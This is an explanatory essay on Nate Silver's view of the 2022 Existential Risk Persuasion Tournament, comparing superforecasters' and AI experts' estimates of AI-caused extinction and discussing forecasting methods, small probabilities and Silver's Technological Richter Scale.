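# Nate Silver on superforecasters, domain experts and the risk of AI catastrophe

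## The 2022 tournament and the gap it found

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 169 people how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe or die out by 2100, and from what cause. Roughly half were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on questions that resolve within a year or two. The rest were domain experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. FRI called the exercise the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) because it rewarded good arguments as well as good forecasts. After four months of argument, the two groups still disagreed widely.

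Nate Silver discusses this result in *On the Edge* (2024), a book about gamblers, investors and others who live by calculated risk. Silver played online poker for a living before founding FiveThirtyEight, the website that got American readers used to election forecasts in percentages. Readers can check such forecasts across many races, because candidates given a 70% chance should win about 70% of the time. Nobody can check a forecast of human extinction this way, so any probability for it depends on someone's judgment. In the tournament, the people with the best forecasting records and the people who knew most about AI gave probabilities that differed about eightfold.

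### Where superforecasters come from

The idea grew out of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work. From the 1980s to the early 2000s, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that the average expert did little better than chance, and worse than crude statistical rules such as assuming that a trend will continue.

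In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, began a four-year contest in forecasting world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers entered it with the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, asked them for probabilities on geopolitical questions and scored their forecasts as the outcomes became known. Each year the project named roughly the top 2% of them superforecasters. Most of these stayed near the top the following year, which would not happen by luck alone.

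How much this proves about experts is debatable. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) is a long interview with Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who runs FRI with Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg. He summarizes the Good Judgment research modestly, saying that ordinary people forecast as well as experts, or perhaps better, in some domains. The questions were about such things as foreign elections, the price of gold and whether protests would break out in a given country, and none were about the end of the century.

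### How the tournament worked

Karger and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The best-known estimates of extinction risk at the time were the philosopher Toby Ord's personal guesses, published in a table in *The Precipice* (2020). Other estimates used definitions so different that nobody could compare them. FRI spent about six months on wording. The tournament defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as the end of humanity or its fall below 5,000 people. Both definitions depend only on how many people die or survive, so neither covers a future in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines.

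Bridget Williams and Rose Hadshar, two researchers who wrote up parts of the results with FRI, give different counts of the participants. Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, while Hadshar reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's own table of AI forecasts includes 88 superforecasters, more than her total of 80.

The superforecasters came through Good Judgment Inc., the company that grew out of Tetlock's project. They had either earned the title in the original research or done very well in the company's later tournaments. To find experts, FRI advertised, wrote to academic departments, laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and asked its contacts to spread the word. The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, offered questions on AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear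 war over periods from under three years to more than thirty. About 500 people applied, and analysts sorted them by publications and work history.

"Expert" therefore covers a wide range. Williams counts eight graduate students among the 14 specialists in biological risk. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to do the most good per dollar or hour, and many had worried about AI for years before the tournament. That probably raised the expert median, though selection could also have narrowed the gap between the groups. Karger suspects that some of the most alarmed experts had no time for a four-month exercise, and three superforecasters declined to take part because they thought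 the risks too remote to bother with.

The forecasting then went through four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
2. FRI put superforecasters on teams with superforecasters, and experts on teams with experts from all fields. Team members compared forecasts and revised them.
3. FRI merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts now argued with each other and revised again.
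4. Each team looked at the forecasts of the other teams and made its last changes.

Everyone had to answer the main questions about catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Participants also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the most expensive AI training run would cost by 2024. They explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words. Each team also kept a shared page with the best arguments for its median forecast, the arguments for a higher or lower one, and the points its members could not agree on. Teammates voted on whose comments had helped most, and the winners received cash.

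Paying for accuracy is easy when a question resolves soon. FRI put money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they state what they really believe. The best-known example, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster with the lowest total wins. If the event happens, an 80% forecast scores 0.04 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25.

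Paying participants once a question resolves won't work for a question about 2100, since few of them will be alive to receive the money. FRI instead used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* had proposed for such questions. Participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and FRI paid them according to how close those predictions were. The hope is that the best way to predict what careful people will conclude is to think the question through carefully yourself. Karger and colleagues had earlier found some evidence for this when they split 1,500 members of the public into three equal groups and gave them questions that would resolve soon. People paid for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as those paid for being right, and both groups did better than people paid nothing for accuracy.

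How well the method works depends on whose opinion people are asked to predict, since guessing a random passer-by's would reward very little thought. It also did not directly determine the headline results, because FRI mainly reports the medians of participants' own beliefs, and no bonus depended on those.

### The forecasts for 2100

In the expert column of the table below, the figures for AI come from about 30 AI experts, while the figures for all causes come from all the domain experts, including those who study pandemics or nuclear weapons.

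| Outcome by 2100 | Experts asked | Expert median | Superforecaster median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from any cause | All domain experts | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | All domain experts | 20% | 9% |

How far apart the superforecasters and domain experts look depends partly on whether you compare their forecasts by difference or by ratio. Their probabilities of extinction from AI differ by less than three percentage points, but the experts' forecast implies eight times as many expected deaths. For catastrophe from any cause, the gap is eleven points, but the experts' probability is only a little over twice as high.

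Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction from asteroids, supervolcanoes and other causes outside human control at about 0.004%, which is evidence against the idea that experts exaggerate every danger. Geology and astronomy supply a base rate for these events, a record of how often they have happened, and with that to start from, the two groups agreed. They disagreed about nuclear war, where the nuclear experts' figure for extinction was roughly seven times the superforecasters' 0.07%.

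The superforecasters also expected AI to keep advancing. Their median date for an advanced AI system, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. They expected AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2050, while the experts expected this by 2038. The two groups disagreed more sharply about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% or 3%. So much of the disagreement was about how far capable AI would disrupt the world, and how well governments and companies would control it.

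The written arguments, which Hadshar summarises, are consistent with this. Superforecasters and others who gave low probabilities doubted that anyone would give an AI control of nuclear weapons, and expected regulation to arrive as the danger became plain. They also argued that reducing humanity below 5,000 would be logistically hard, because two million people live in the Sahara, some tribes have no contact with the outside world, and an AI would have to hunt down nearly all of them. That is a good argument against extinction but a much weaker one against catastrophe, which may be why the ratio between the groups' estimates is smaller when the threshold is the death of 10% of humanity. Participants who gave high probabilities answered that an AI able to improve itself might invent weapons nobody has thought of, that militaries and firms would hand over control because it was efficient, and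 that things need to go wrong only once.

People who gave high odds of an AI catastrophe also tended to give high odds for pandemics and nuclear war. They may have had a considered view that civilisation is fragile, or they may have been gloomy people. Karger does not think the data can distinguish between these explanations.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates people on how well they predict others' answers, gave only weak support to the superforecasters' view. The fifth of AI experts who did this best gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction from AI, compared with 3% for AI experts overall, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts, but Hadshar notes that their whole advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small group who have discussed forecasts with each other for years. The two groups were equally good at predicting experts' answers.

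### Four months of argument

Before any discussion, the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points had halved, almost entirely because the experts lowered their forecasts, but their median was still eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times.

Even that movement is doubtful. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final group was somewhat different from the original one. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, but the participants had spent months reading each other's reasons. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash".

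The format may have been part of the problem. Participants debated only in writing on a website, with no calls and no moderator to keep discussions on topic. In one exchange, an expert based a forecast on Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that the book was one philosopher's opinion, not evidence, and they got no further. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who did worry about AI, complained that the tournament spread the debate over 59 questions instead of focusing on the few that mattered, and that discussion had mostly stopped after a couple of weeks. Other participants remembered careless answers, including a forecast that fewer than 100 more humans would ever be born. Karger, who read the discussions during the tournament, found some excellent and thought others resembled a squabble between ten-year-olds.

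Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) give a less charitable explanation in their peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. They argue that the stalemate is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already thought, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong, than if they were weighing evidence impartially. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

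The second observation does suggest a bubble, but the first is weaker evidence than it looks. As Karger pointed out in the interview, someone who expects AI to improve exponentially and someone who expects it to level off can agree in good faith about the next two years, because the two curves look alike at the start. For the same reason, the short-run questions were never likely to settle much of the disagreement. When they came due, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

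The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The trouble with very small probabilities

FRI does not claim that the true risk lies between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. "We don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", Karger said, and both groups could be wrong in the same direction. Most of what researchers know about good forecasting comes from questions with true probabilities between about 20% and 80%.

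Forecasts of very low probabilities have had so little study because they are hard to score. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, a forecaster who said 3% gets a penalty of 0.0009 under the Brier score, and one who said 0.38% gets about 0.00001. Both scores are nearly perfect. Telling the two forecasters apart would take roughly a thousand comparable events, of which the first would expect 30 to happen and the second about four.

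An experiment with the public shows how unstable such estimates can be. FRI asked several hundred people, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, for the same probabilities. Their medians were 2% for extinction from AI and 5% for extinction from any cause, between those of the superforecasters and the experts. FRI then asked the same people again, this time giving them a short list of rare events and their actual odds, such as death by lightning, but no new arguments about AI. Both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, to one in 30 million for extinction from AI and one in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

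The lower figures are not necessarily more accurate. The second version of the question also asked for odds instead of percentages, and people may well associate odds with very rare events, such as winning the lottery or being struck by lightning. When FRI later removed the rarest events from the list, several people picked the lowest number left. They may have meant only that the risk was very small. But a reference point can help. Rodriguez first guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was less than one in a million. After Karger mentioned that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, Rodriguez changed the guess to one in 70,000, close to the figure of roughly one in 50,000 that Karger had in mind.

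Superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates should be harder to shift, since superforecasters work with probabilities constantly and many of the AI experts had settled opinions before they signed up. But FRI had also given participants background material on AI, in which one reader of Hadshar found seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%. The AI experts' first median was 6%. That could be coincidence, or well-informed people may all have read the same few authors. By the time of the 2024 interview, FRI had not yet tried the list of rare events on either group, so it was unknown how far the list would have moved the 3% or the 0.38%.

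## How Silver weighs the two groups

Silver leans towards the AI experts. He explained why in September 2024, a month after *On the Edge* came out, on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good. The host, Rob Wiblin, said he was somewhat surprised that Silver "would probably go with the AI experts" over the superforecasters, and Silver didn't dispute this. Wiblin had rounded the two extinction forecasts to 2% and 0.2%, which makes the experts' forecast ten times as high as the superforecasters' instead of eight, but Silver's answer didn't depend on the exact numbers.

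### Why he sides with the experts

Forecasters often distinguish between an inside view, which starts from the details of the case, and an outside view, which starts from how similar cases have turned out. Silver told Wiblin that people with the inside view usually know more but may judge worse, because they have never studied forecasting, are too close to their data, or have an incentive to reach a particular answer. Tetlock's early research was consistent with this. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls the psychologist Daniel Kahneman joking that the average expert in those studies would struggle to beat an attentive reader of *The New York Times*. Tetlock says that is more or less what the data showed.

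Silver thinks AI experts are an exception. He said many of them have a grounding in the rationalist community, a loose network of people who study cognitive biases and try to reason in probabilities, so they already know most of what makes superforecasters good. If that is right, superforecasters have little advantage to offset the experts' greater knowledge of AI.

Wiblin objected that some people may have become AI experts because they were already worried. Silver agreed that a survey of AI safety specialists alone would have this problem, but he pointed to surveys by the researcher Katja Grace. He remembered them as including engineers at AI companies and having medians of up to 5% or 10%, though he didn't say for what outcome. Karger, in the interview with Rodriguez, describes Grace's sample a little differently, as drawn from authors of computer science papers. Under either description,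 the sample extends well beyond people whose job is to work on AI risk.

This reply undercuts Silver's first argument. He trusts AI experts because they have absorbed the rationalists' habits of thought, but the experts who have done so are the ones most likely to have entered the field out of worry. The typical author of a computer science paper is less likely to have entered for that reason, but also has no particular training in forecasting. Grace's surveys show that the worry is widespread among people who know the technology, which deserves some weight, but they don't show that these people are good at estimating small probabilities.

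Knowing about cognitive biases doesn't prove that someone avoids them. Superforecasters earned their title through their scores on hundreds of questions, and few AI experts have a comparable record. But the superforecasters' record comes from other subjects, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups performed about equally well on the tournament's own short-run questions.

Silver harshly criticized the rationalists and effective altruists in the same interview. He worried about groupthink among people working on AI risk and wanted them to take more of an outside view. He said one could tell most of the two movements' intellectual history by profiling ten or twelve people. He also thought that effective altruists learn less than gamblers do about the limits of their models, because they seldom lose money when they are wrong. They may start with what they openly call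 a rough guess and end up too committed to it.

He raised a related problem when he and Wiblin discussed prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Experts may expect a candidate to win because bettors do, while the bettors expect it because the experts do. An observer who treats the two as separate evidence will be overconfident. Silver did not apply this to AI experts, but the same could be true of them. If thirty of them formed their views by reading the same dozen people, their median is much less informative than thirty independent judgments would be. That is a good reason not to ignore the superforecasters, whose opinions about AI had at least partly different origins.

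Silver's approach to modelling also suggests a compromise. Speaking about election models, he said that when two reasonable ways of building a model give radically different answers, you almost certainly have to find some way to average them. He did not apply this rule to the tournament. The ordinary average of the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% is about 1.7%. The geometric mean, which treats a doubling and a halving as equal steps, is about 1.1%.

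Silver still has some confidence in superforecasters. He agreed with one of Wiblin's colleagues that forecasting is more like poker than chess, because even the best can have long losing streaks against amateurs. But in August 2025 he expected superforecasters to outperform AI for another decade, according to *Nate Silver on AI and AI as superforecasters* (2025). That prediction already looks doubtful. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a founder whose AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market.

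### Foxes, hedgehogs and the Village

Silver also sorts forecasters by how they think. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin divided thinkers into foxes, who know many things, and hedgehogs, who know one big thing. Tetlock used the distinction in his study of political experts and found that the foxes made better forecasts. Karpf (2024) notes in *‘On the Edge’ Puts Its Bets in the Wrong Places* that Silver had already introduced readers to the idea in his first book, *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Silver returns to it in *On the Edge*, where he further divides people into "mavericks" and "mediators", according to The Daily Economy's *Poker is Fun, AI is Intimidating*.

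The most important hedgehog on AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the rationalist community, who argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Peter McCluskey, the superforecaster who complained about the tournament's format, reports in *Book review*, his blog post on *On the Edge*, that Silver listened fairly carefully to Yudkowsky and found him a bit too much of a hedgehog. Silver prefers a range of more uncertain models, such as those suggested by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher best known for estimating when transformative AI might arrive. Cotra took a typical fox's approach by weighing several assumptions about how much computing power it would need.

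Silver sides with the experts but not with the most alarmed of them, since the median AI expert's 3% is much closer to the superforecasters' 0.38% than to Yudkowsky's near-certainty. Unworried people can be hedgehogs too. One participant remembered a teammate who said that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world.

Tetlock's evidence for foxes comes from political and economic questions whose answers became known. On such questions, a person with one big theory is often wrong, and someone who mixes several theories avoids the worst mistakes. That is a reason to distrust anyone who is nearly certain that AI will or won't cause a catastrophe. But it can't show that Yudkowsky's argument is wrong, because if one consideration does decide the outcome, mixing it with others makes the forecast worse.

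Silver also criticises people who pay too little attention to AI experts. *On the Edge* contrasts two American elites, the River and the Village. The River consists of gamblers, investors, technology founders and others who think in probabilities and like taking risks. The Village consists of people in government, much of the media and parts of academia, mostly on the centre-left. McCluskey reports that Silver criticises the Village for ignoring what he calls the scientific consensus on AI risk.

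McCluskey thinks "consensus" is too strong a word, because experts disagree about how likely AI is to go rogue, and some don't even think it would be bad if AI replaced humanity. But he agrees that no earlier invention worried so many of the people who understood it. Both points can be true if experts agree only that the risk deserves to be taken seriously. A median estimate of 3% is high enough to justify that, and 0.38% arguably is too.

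The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Book Review*, quotes Silver's remark that Silicon Valley distrusts the "trust the experts" mantra that the Village prizes. On AI the roles are reversed, and Silver wants the Village to listen to experts, many of whom work in Silicon Valley. But he does not want AI left to them alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, he told Wiblin, governments consulted too few economists, and he wonders whether AI has the opposite problem. He would like to see anthropologists, linguists and more religious believers working on it.

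Silver's sources on AI came largely from a small circle. Mowshowitz names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Roon, a pseudonymous writer on AI; Cotra; Yudkowsky; Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong; and the blogger Scott Alexander. Silver also spoke to Mowshowitz but did not quote him. These sources disagree a good deal, but all of them take very powerful AI seriously, and most have ties to the rationalists. Silver may therefore have formed a better opinion of AI experts' reasoning than he would have from a random sample of them.

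### Whether the two camps got along

According to McCluskey, Silver writes that participants who disagreed about AI risk "really didn't get along". McCluskey thinks this is wrong, but is unsure whether the mistake is Silver's or Tetlock's. He got along well with the people he disagreed with, and everyone who argued about AI seemed to him sane, fairly competent and as impartial as the limited time allowed. They disagreed only about a few factual claims, though very important ones. He considers the rest of the book at least 95% correct.

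The evidence that other forecasters chose to look at frustrated McCluskey. His own worry rested on many small impressions from using AI systems. In *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, he estimates that the most general AI replaced around 10% of human cognition in 2022, up from under 1% a decade earlier, and that the growth looked faster than linear. He tried to turn this impression into solid evidence but failed. He expected sceptics to suspect him of choosing numbers that fitted his conclusion, and he admits that good forecasters have to resist many attempts to direct their attention. The difficulty of conveying years of impressions in a written comment could explain much of the stalemate without any ill will.

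Another participant shared McCluskey's view that the debate lacked depth, but blamed the other side. He thought most of the people worried about AI had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had not engaged with serious critics such as Quintin Pope, a researcher who thinks AI will be easier to control than Yudkowsky does. In his view, the format worked well enough when people differed by degree, but not for AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals.

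One participant whom FRI had apparently counted as a superforecaster said he wasn't one. He remembered that only about a third of his group joined the discussion, and that it was barely better than one among ordinary people online. A biology expert said that on AI questions he had gone along with everyone else's predictions. His answers would not have affected the AI experts' median, but many participants, like him, had no firm opinion on AI.

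McCluskey may have had a friendly team while others quarrelled, and Karger saw both kinds of discussion. If bad temper often kept people from listening, a good moderator might have narrowed the gap. But if most discussions were as civil as McCluskey remembers, better manners would not have helped much, and the participants would have needed more time or better evidence.

### Two other answers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, is more worried about AI than the superforecasters are. In *The Extinction Tournament* (2023) he asked whether he was allowed to look at such a result and still disagree. He thought that many participants, perhaps including some of the AI experts, had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussing them alongside many other questions was not enough to absorb them. He also recognised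 the sceptics' arguments as ones he had already heard and dismissed.

Like Silver, Alexander gives knowledge of the subject more weight than a forecasting record in other fields. One reader replied that the arguments about AI risk contain no long proofs or difficult physics, and that a child could follow the best-known of them. The forecasts give some support to this view. If unfamiliarity had kept the superforecasters' estimates low, months of exposure to the arguments should have raised them, but their median for extinction from AI fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Alexander could reply that the exposure was too shallow to count, as McCluskey's experience suggests. His other reason is weaker, because if you trust forecasters less for rejecting arguments you already accept, you can't learn anything from their disagreement.

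Alexander also suggested a compromise in which people would act on the outside view, as good citizens, but keep their own inside-view estimates intact so that others don't count the same opinions twice. If an AI expert privately believes the risk is 10% but reports 3% out of respect for the superforecasters, anyone who then averages the experts with the superforecasters counts the superforecasters twice. Silver sees the same circularity in prediction markets.

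Karger declines to choose between the groups. He can see why people would trust superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in normal times, and why they would prefer the experts if AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it. Silver's case for the experts is similar, but it depends on how well they reason rather than on how fast the field moves. Karger also resists averaging the groups, since both could be wrong in the same direction.

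Karger recommends trying both numbers instead. The economist Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the new dangers it brings, and many of his results depended on whose forecasts he used. Karger says that if a conclusion holds with either group's figure, you needn't choose between them, and if it doesn't, you should be less sure of the conclusion. Rodriguez pointed out that people sometimes have to settle on a number. A precaution that is worth taking only if the risk is above 1% makes sense at 3% but not at 0.38%, and Karger's advice doesn't help a government decide whether to take it.

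He hopes such cases are rarer than they look. People whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still support the same policies, such as making AI companies legally liable for harm. Silver's view on halting AI is an example. Wiblin put Silver's estimate of the risk of "doom" at 2–20%. For some people, that term includes futures in which humanity survives but loses control. Even so, Silver thinks it would be selfish of people in rich countries to stop AI for decades, because much of the world is still far from their standard of living. Someone who shared that concern and accepted the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% would have even less reason to stop it. The choice between the groups matters more for the shorter pauses that Silver is willing to consider.

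## How Silver estimates the chance of an event with no precedent

Forecasters like to start from a base rate, but human extinction hardly has one. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for events that have never happened. After *n* trials without the event, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). For extinction, the result depends almost entirely on which part of the past you think resembles the future. Our species has survived about 3,000 centuries, so the rule gives about a 0.03% chance of extinction in the next century. But almost none of those centuries had computers. If you count only the four years since ChatGPT came out, the rule gives a one in six chance of extinction in the coming year.

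Base rates can mislead even when there is a long record, and there is no record of machines taking over. Silver gave the example of papal elections, which cardinals have held for nearly a thousand years, when the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed him in July 2025 for the podcast episode *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (2025). As he remembered it, the betting markets on that year's election never gave the eventual winner, Leo XIV, more than about a 1% chance. He thought the bettors had become overconfident about a system they had no inside knowledge of, and where the outside view was only marginally useful.

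### Whether to state a number at all

Silver still gives numerical estimates for unprecedented events. In the same interview, Cowen mentioned that prediction markets had at times given Donald Trump a 6% or 7% chance of being the next Republican nominee, although the Constitution bars him from a third term. Silver thought the chance of Trump running again was probably about 2%, and called even that "alarmingly high". Using a percentage makes it easier to say that something almost certainly won't happen but is still much too likely.

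Silver also uses probabilities to decide what to ignore. Cowen asked whether he took seriously Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of heaven makes it worth believing in God because the reward is infinite. Silver put the probability at 0.001, or 0.1%, and said he didn't worry about it. He was glad that some people think about such remote possibilities, but preferred to work on tractable problems himself. Someone could dismiss AI extinction in the same way, as a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous loss. That comparison fails at the AI experts' estimate of 3%, but it is harder to dismiss at the superforecasters' 0.38%, which is only about four times the probability Silver gave heaven.

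In September 2026 these numbers reached many people who had never heard of p(doom). Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the AI company Anthropic, accused leading AI labs of "gambling with our lives" in a public post. It drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%.

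The economist Tim Harford doubts that trading such figures does much good. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he notes that Tetlock's remedy for vague prophecies is to tie them to something measurable, set a deadline and wait, which doesn't work for human extinction. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford also points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides informing a decision, such as making conversation, getting attention or building a reputation. Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster, had little success applying Newton's ideas to the economy but did well by advertising the forecasts that had come true.

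An accurate forecast can still be useless to the people who have to act on it. Harford retells a story from the strategist Kees van der Heijden about planners at a mainframe manufacturer who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked whether people would want that power from mainframes or from laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government given a 5% estimate of the chance of doom still doesn't know whether to guard against engineered viruses or against handing too much power to machines.

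This is a good reason not to stop at a number, but a weaker reason not to estimate one. Harford worries that AI distracts people from nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but judging whether it gets too much attention requires some idea of how the risks compare. The tournament's superforecasters, who were not alarmists about AI, thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100.

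Some figures are also much more clearly defined than others. Hubinger's estimate has a clear outcome and a deadline, although nobody could collect on the bet. The 2–20% that Wiblin attributed to Silver in September 2024 was for "doom", which people define differently.

Tetlock is now involved in a project that aims to avoid this wait. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems forecast how likely AI is to cause disasters of various sizes, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the death of a tenth of humanity. People can observe the smaller losses, which may provide evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of the largest disaster at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%, close to the 9% superforecasters gave in 2022 for the much longer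 period to 2100.

### The Technological Richter Scale

Silver also uses common small events to think about rare large ones. In *On the Edge*, he rates inventions from 1 to 10 on what he calls the Technological Richter Scale, by how much they change the world. He borrows two features from the scale for earthquakes. Each step up means ten times the effect, and each step up is also about ten times rarer. (For real earthquakes, the factor of ten applies to how far the ground moves. The energy released goes up about thirtyfold.)

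On Silver's scale, a 1 is a half-formed thought in the shower, and a 5 is a commercial success that matters within its category, such as Cool Ranch Doritos. Post-it notes are a low 6. The dispute about AI concerns the top four levels.

| Level | What it means | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | One of the leading inventions of a decade | Credit cards, social media |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
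| 9 | One of the most important inventions in history | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking control of the world from humans |

Silver then charts how good or bad the outcome might be if AI ends up at each of these levels. He allows for some bad outcomes even at levels 7 and 8. At level 10, he gives about even odds to a very good outcome and a very bad one.

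Much of the disagreement about p(doom) is then about how far up the scale AI will go. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't use Silver's scale, but they compare AI to electricity and the internet, two of his examples of an 8. Someone who expects an 8 can give a very low p(doom) without believing that a superhuman machine would be safe, because they don't expect anyone to build one soon. Someone who expects a 10 may fail to persuade them by explaining why such a machine would be hard to control.

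The tournament's question about economic growth above 15% in a single year came closest to this, since growth that fast would suggest something far bigger than the internet. The two groups' answers differed about tenfold, close to the eightfold gap in their forecasts of extinction.

The scale is less exact than it looks. Silver puts the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which many people would dispute. It is also unclear whether AI could stop at 9. A machine as important as agriculture could probably do much of the research needed to build a better machine, so a 9 might soon become a 10. If so, 10s would not be ten times rarer than 9s for AI.

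### A worked example

Some simple arithmetic shows how two people who agree about level 10 can still give very different probabilities of disaster. The numbers are only an illustration, and neither Silver nor the tournament's forecasters used them. If you ignore the bad outcomes at lower levels, the calculation is:

chance of a very bad outcome = chance that AI reaches level 10 × chance that level 10 goes badly

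If the world gets a level 8 technology once a century and each level is ten times rarer than the one below, a level 9 comes once in 1,000 years and a level 10 once in 10,000 years. The chance of a level 10 in any given century is then about 1%, and with even odds that it goes badly, the risk is 0.5% per century. Someone who thinks past inventions are a poor guide to AI may instead look at what AI can already do and put the chance of a level 10 this century at 20%. With the same even odds, the risk is 10%, twenty times as high.

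The first answer, 0.5% per century, becomes 0.39% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, close to the superforecasters' median of 0.38% for extinction. The match is a coincidence, because the estimate depends on the assumption that an 8 arrives once a century. Silver's three examples of an 8 all came into use within about 150 years, and if one arrives every 50 years instead, the risk doubles.

The figure of once in 10,000 years is even less certain, because nobody has ever seen a level 10 invention and the figure comes only from extending the tenfold rule. Seismologists can check that rule against huge numbers of small tremors, but even for earthquakes it fails at the highest magnitudes. The largest earthquake on record, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5, and no known fault is long enough to produce a 10.

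The calculation also treats AI as a random pick from all possible inventions. By the same tenfold rule, an invention you know is at least an 8 has a 1 in 100 chance of being a 10. If you know it is at least a 9, the chance is 1 in 10, and the risk of a very bad outcome rises to 5%. So someone who moved AI up a level could reasonably raise their estimate tenfold without hearing any new argument about whether AI is dangerous.

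The superforecasters did not reason this way, and Silver's book came out almost two years after they finished. Their doubts about whether AI could kill nearly everyone, or whether governments would let things get that far, mostly lower the second number in the formula. Someone who gives level 10 a 20% chance of arriving and a 2% chance of causing extinction if it does also gets 0.4%. To tell which of the two numbers is behind a low p(doom), you would also need a conditional forecast, which gives the risk if level 10 arrives.

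The bad half of Silver's level 10 may also include futures far less severe than extinction, so the 0.5% and the 10% are hard to compare with any of the tournament's medians.

### When AI would catch up with the superforecasters

Silver has also made forecasts about AI that people can check. In July 2024, on the Conversations with Tyler episode *Nate Silver on Risk-takers, Politicians, and Poker Players*, Tyler Cowen asked him when AI would be as good as one of Tetlock's superforecasters. Cowen guessed three or four years, maybe two. Silver said "15 or 20". He thought prediction was a hard skill that life experience probably helps with, and that AI would struggle most with loosely structured questions. He expected AI to take longer to match people at election forecasting than at most other kinds, because the data are sparse and the forecaster often has to make judgment calls.

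When they spoke again in July 2025, Cowen remembered the forecast as at least 10 to 15 years. Silver didn't correct him and said it was "probably about right". Silver put AI's progress over the past year at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected. Cowen now forecast one to two years.

In the second interview, Silver mainly argued that AI does better on fixed problems than on situations that keep changing. An AI had just reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but he suspected some teaching to the test. Chatbots were still very bad at poker, where a good player has to spot an opponent's weakness and exploit it within seconds. He also doubted that an AI could learn a superforecaster's judgment by imitation. Silver thought that copying the taste of his partner, an artist, would never make him better than a B+ judge of art, and he said that a B+ trader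 is often on the losing side in markets.

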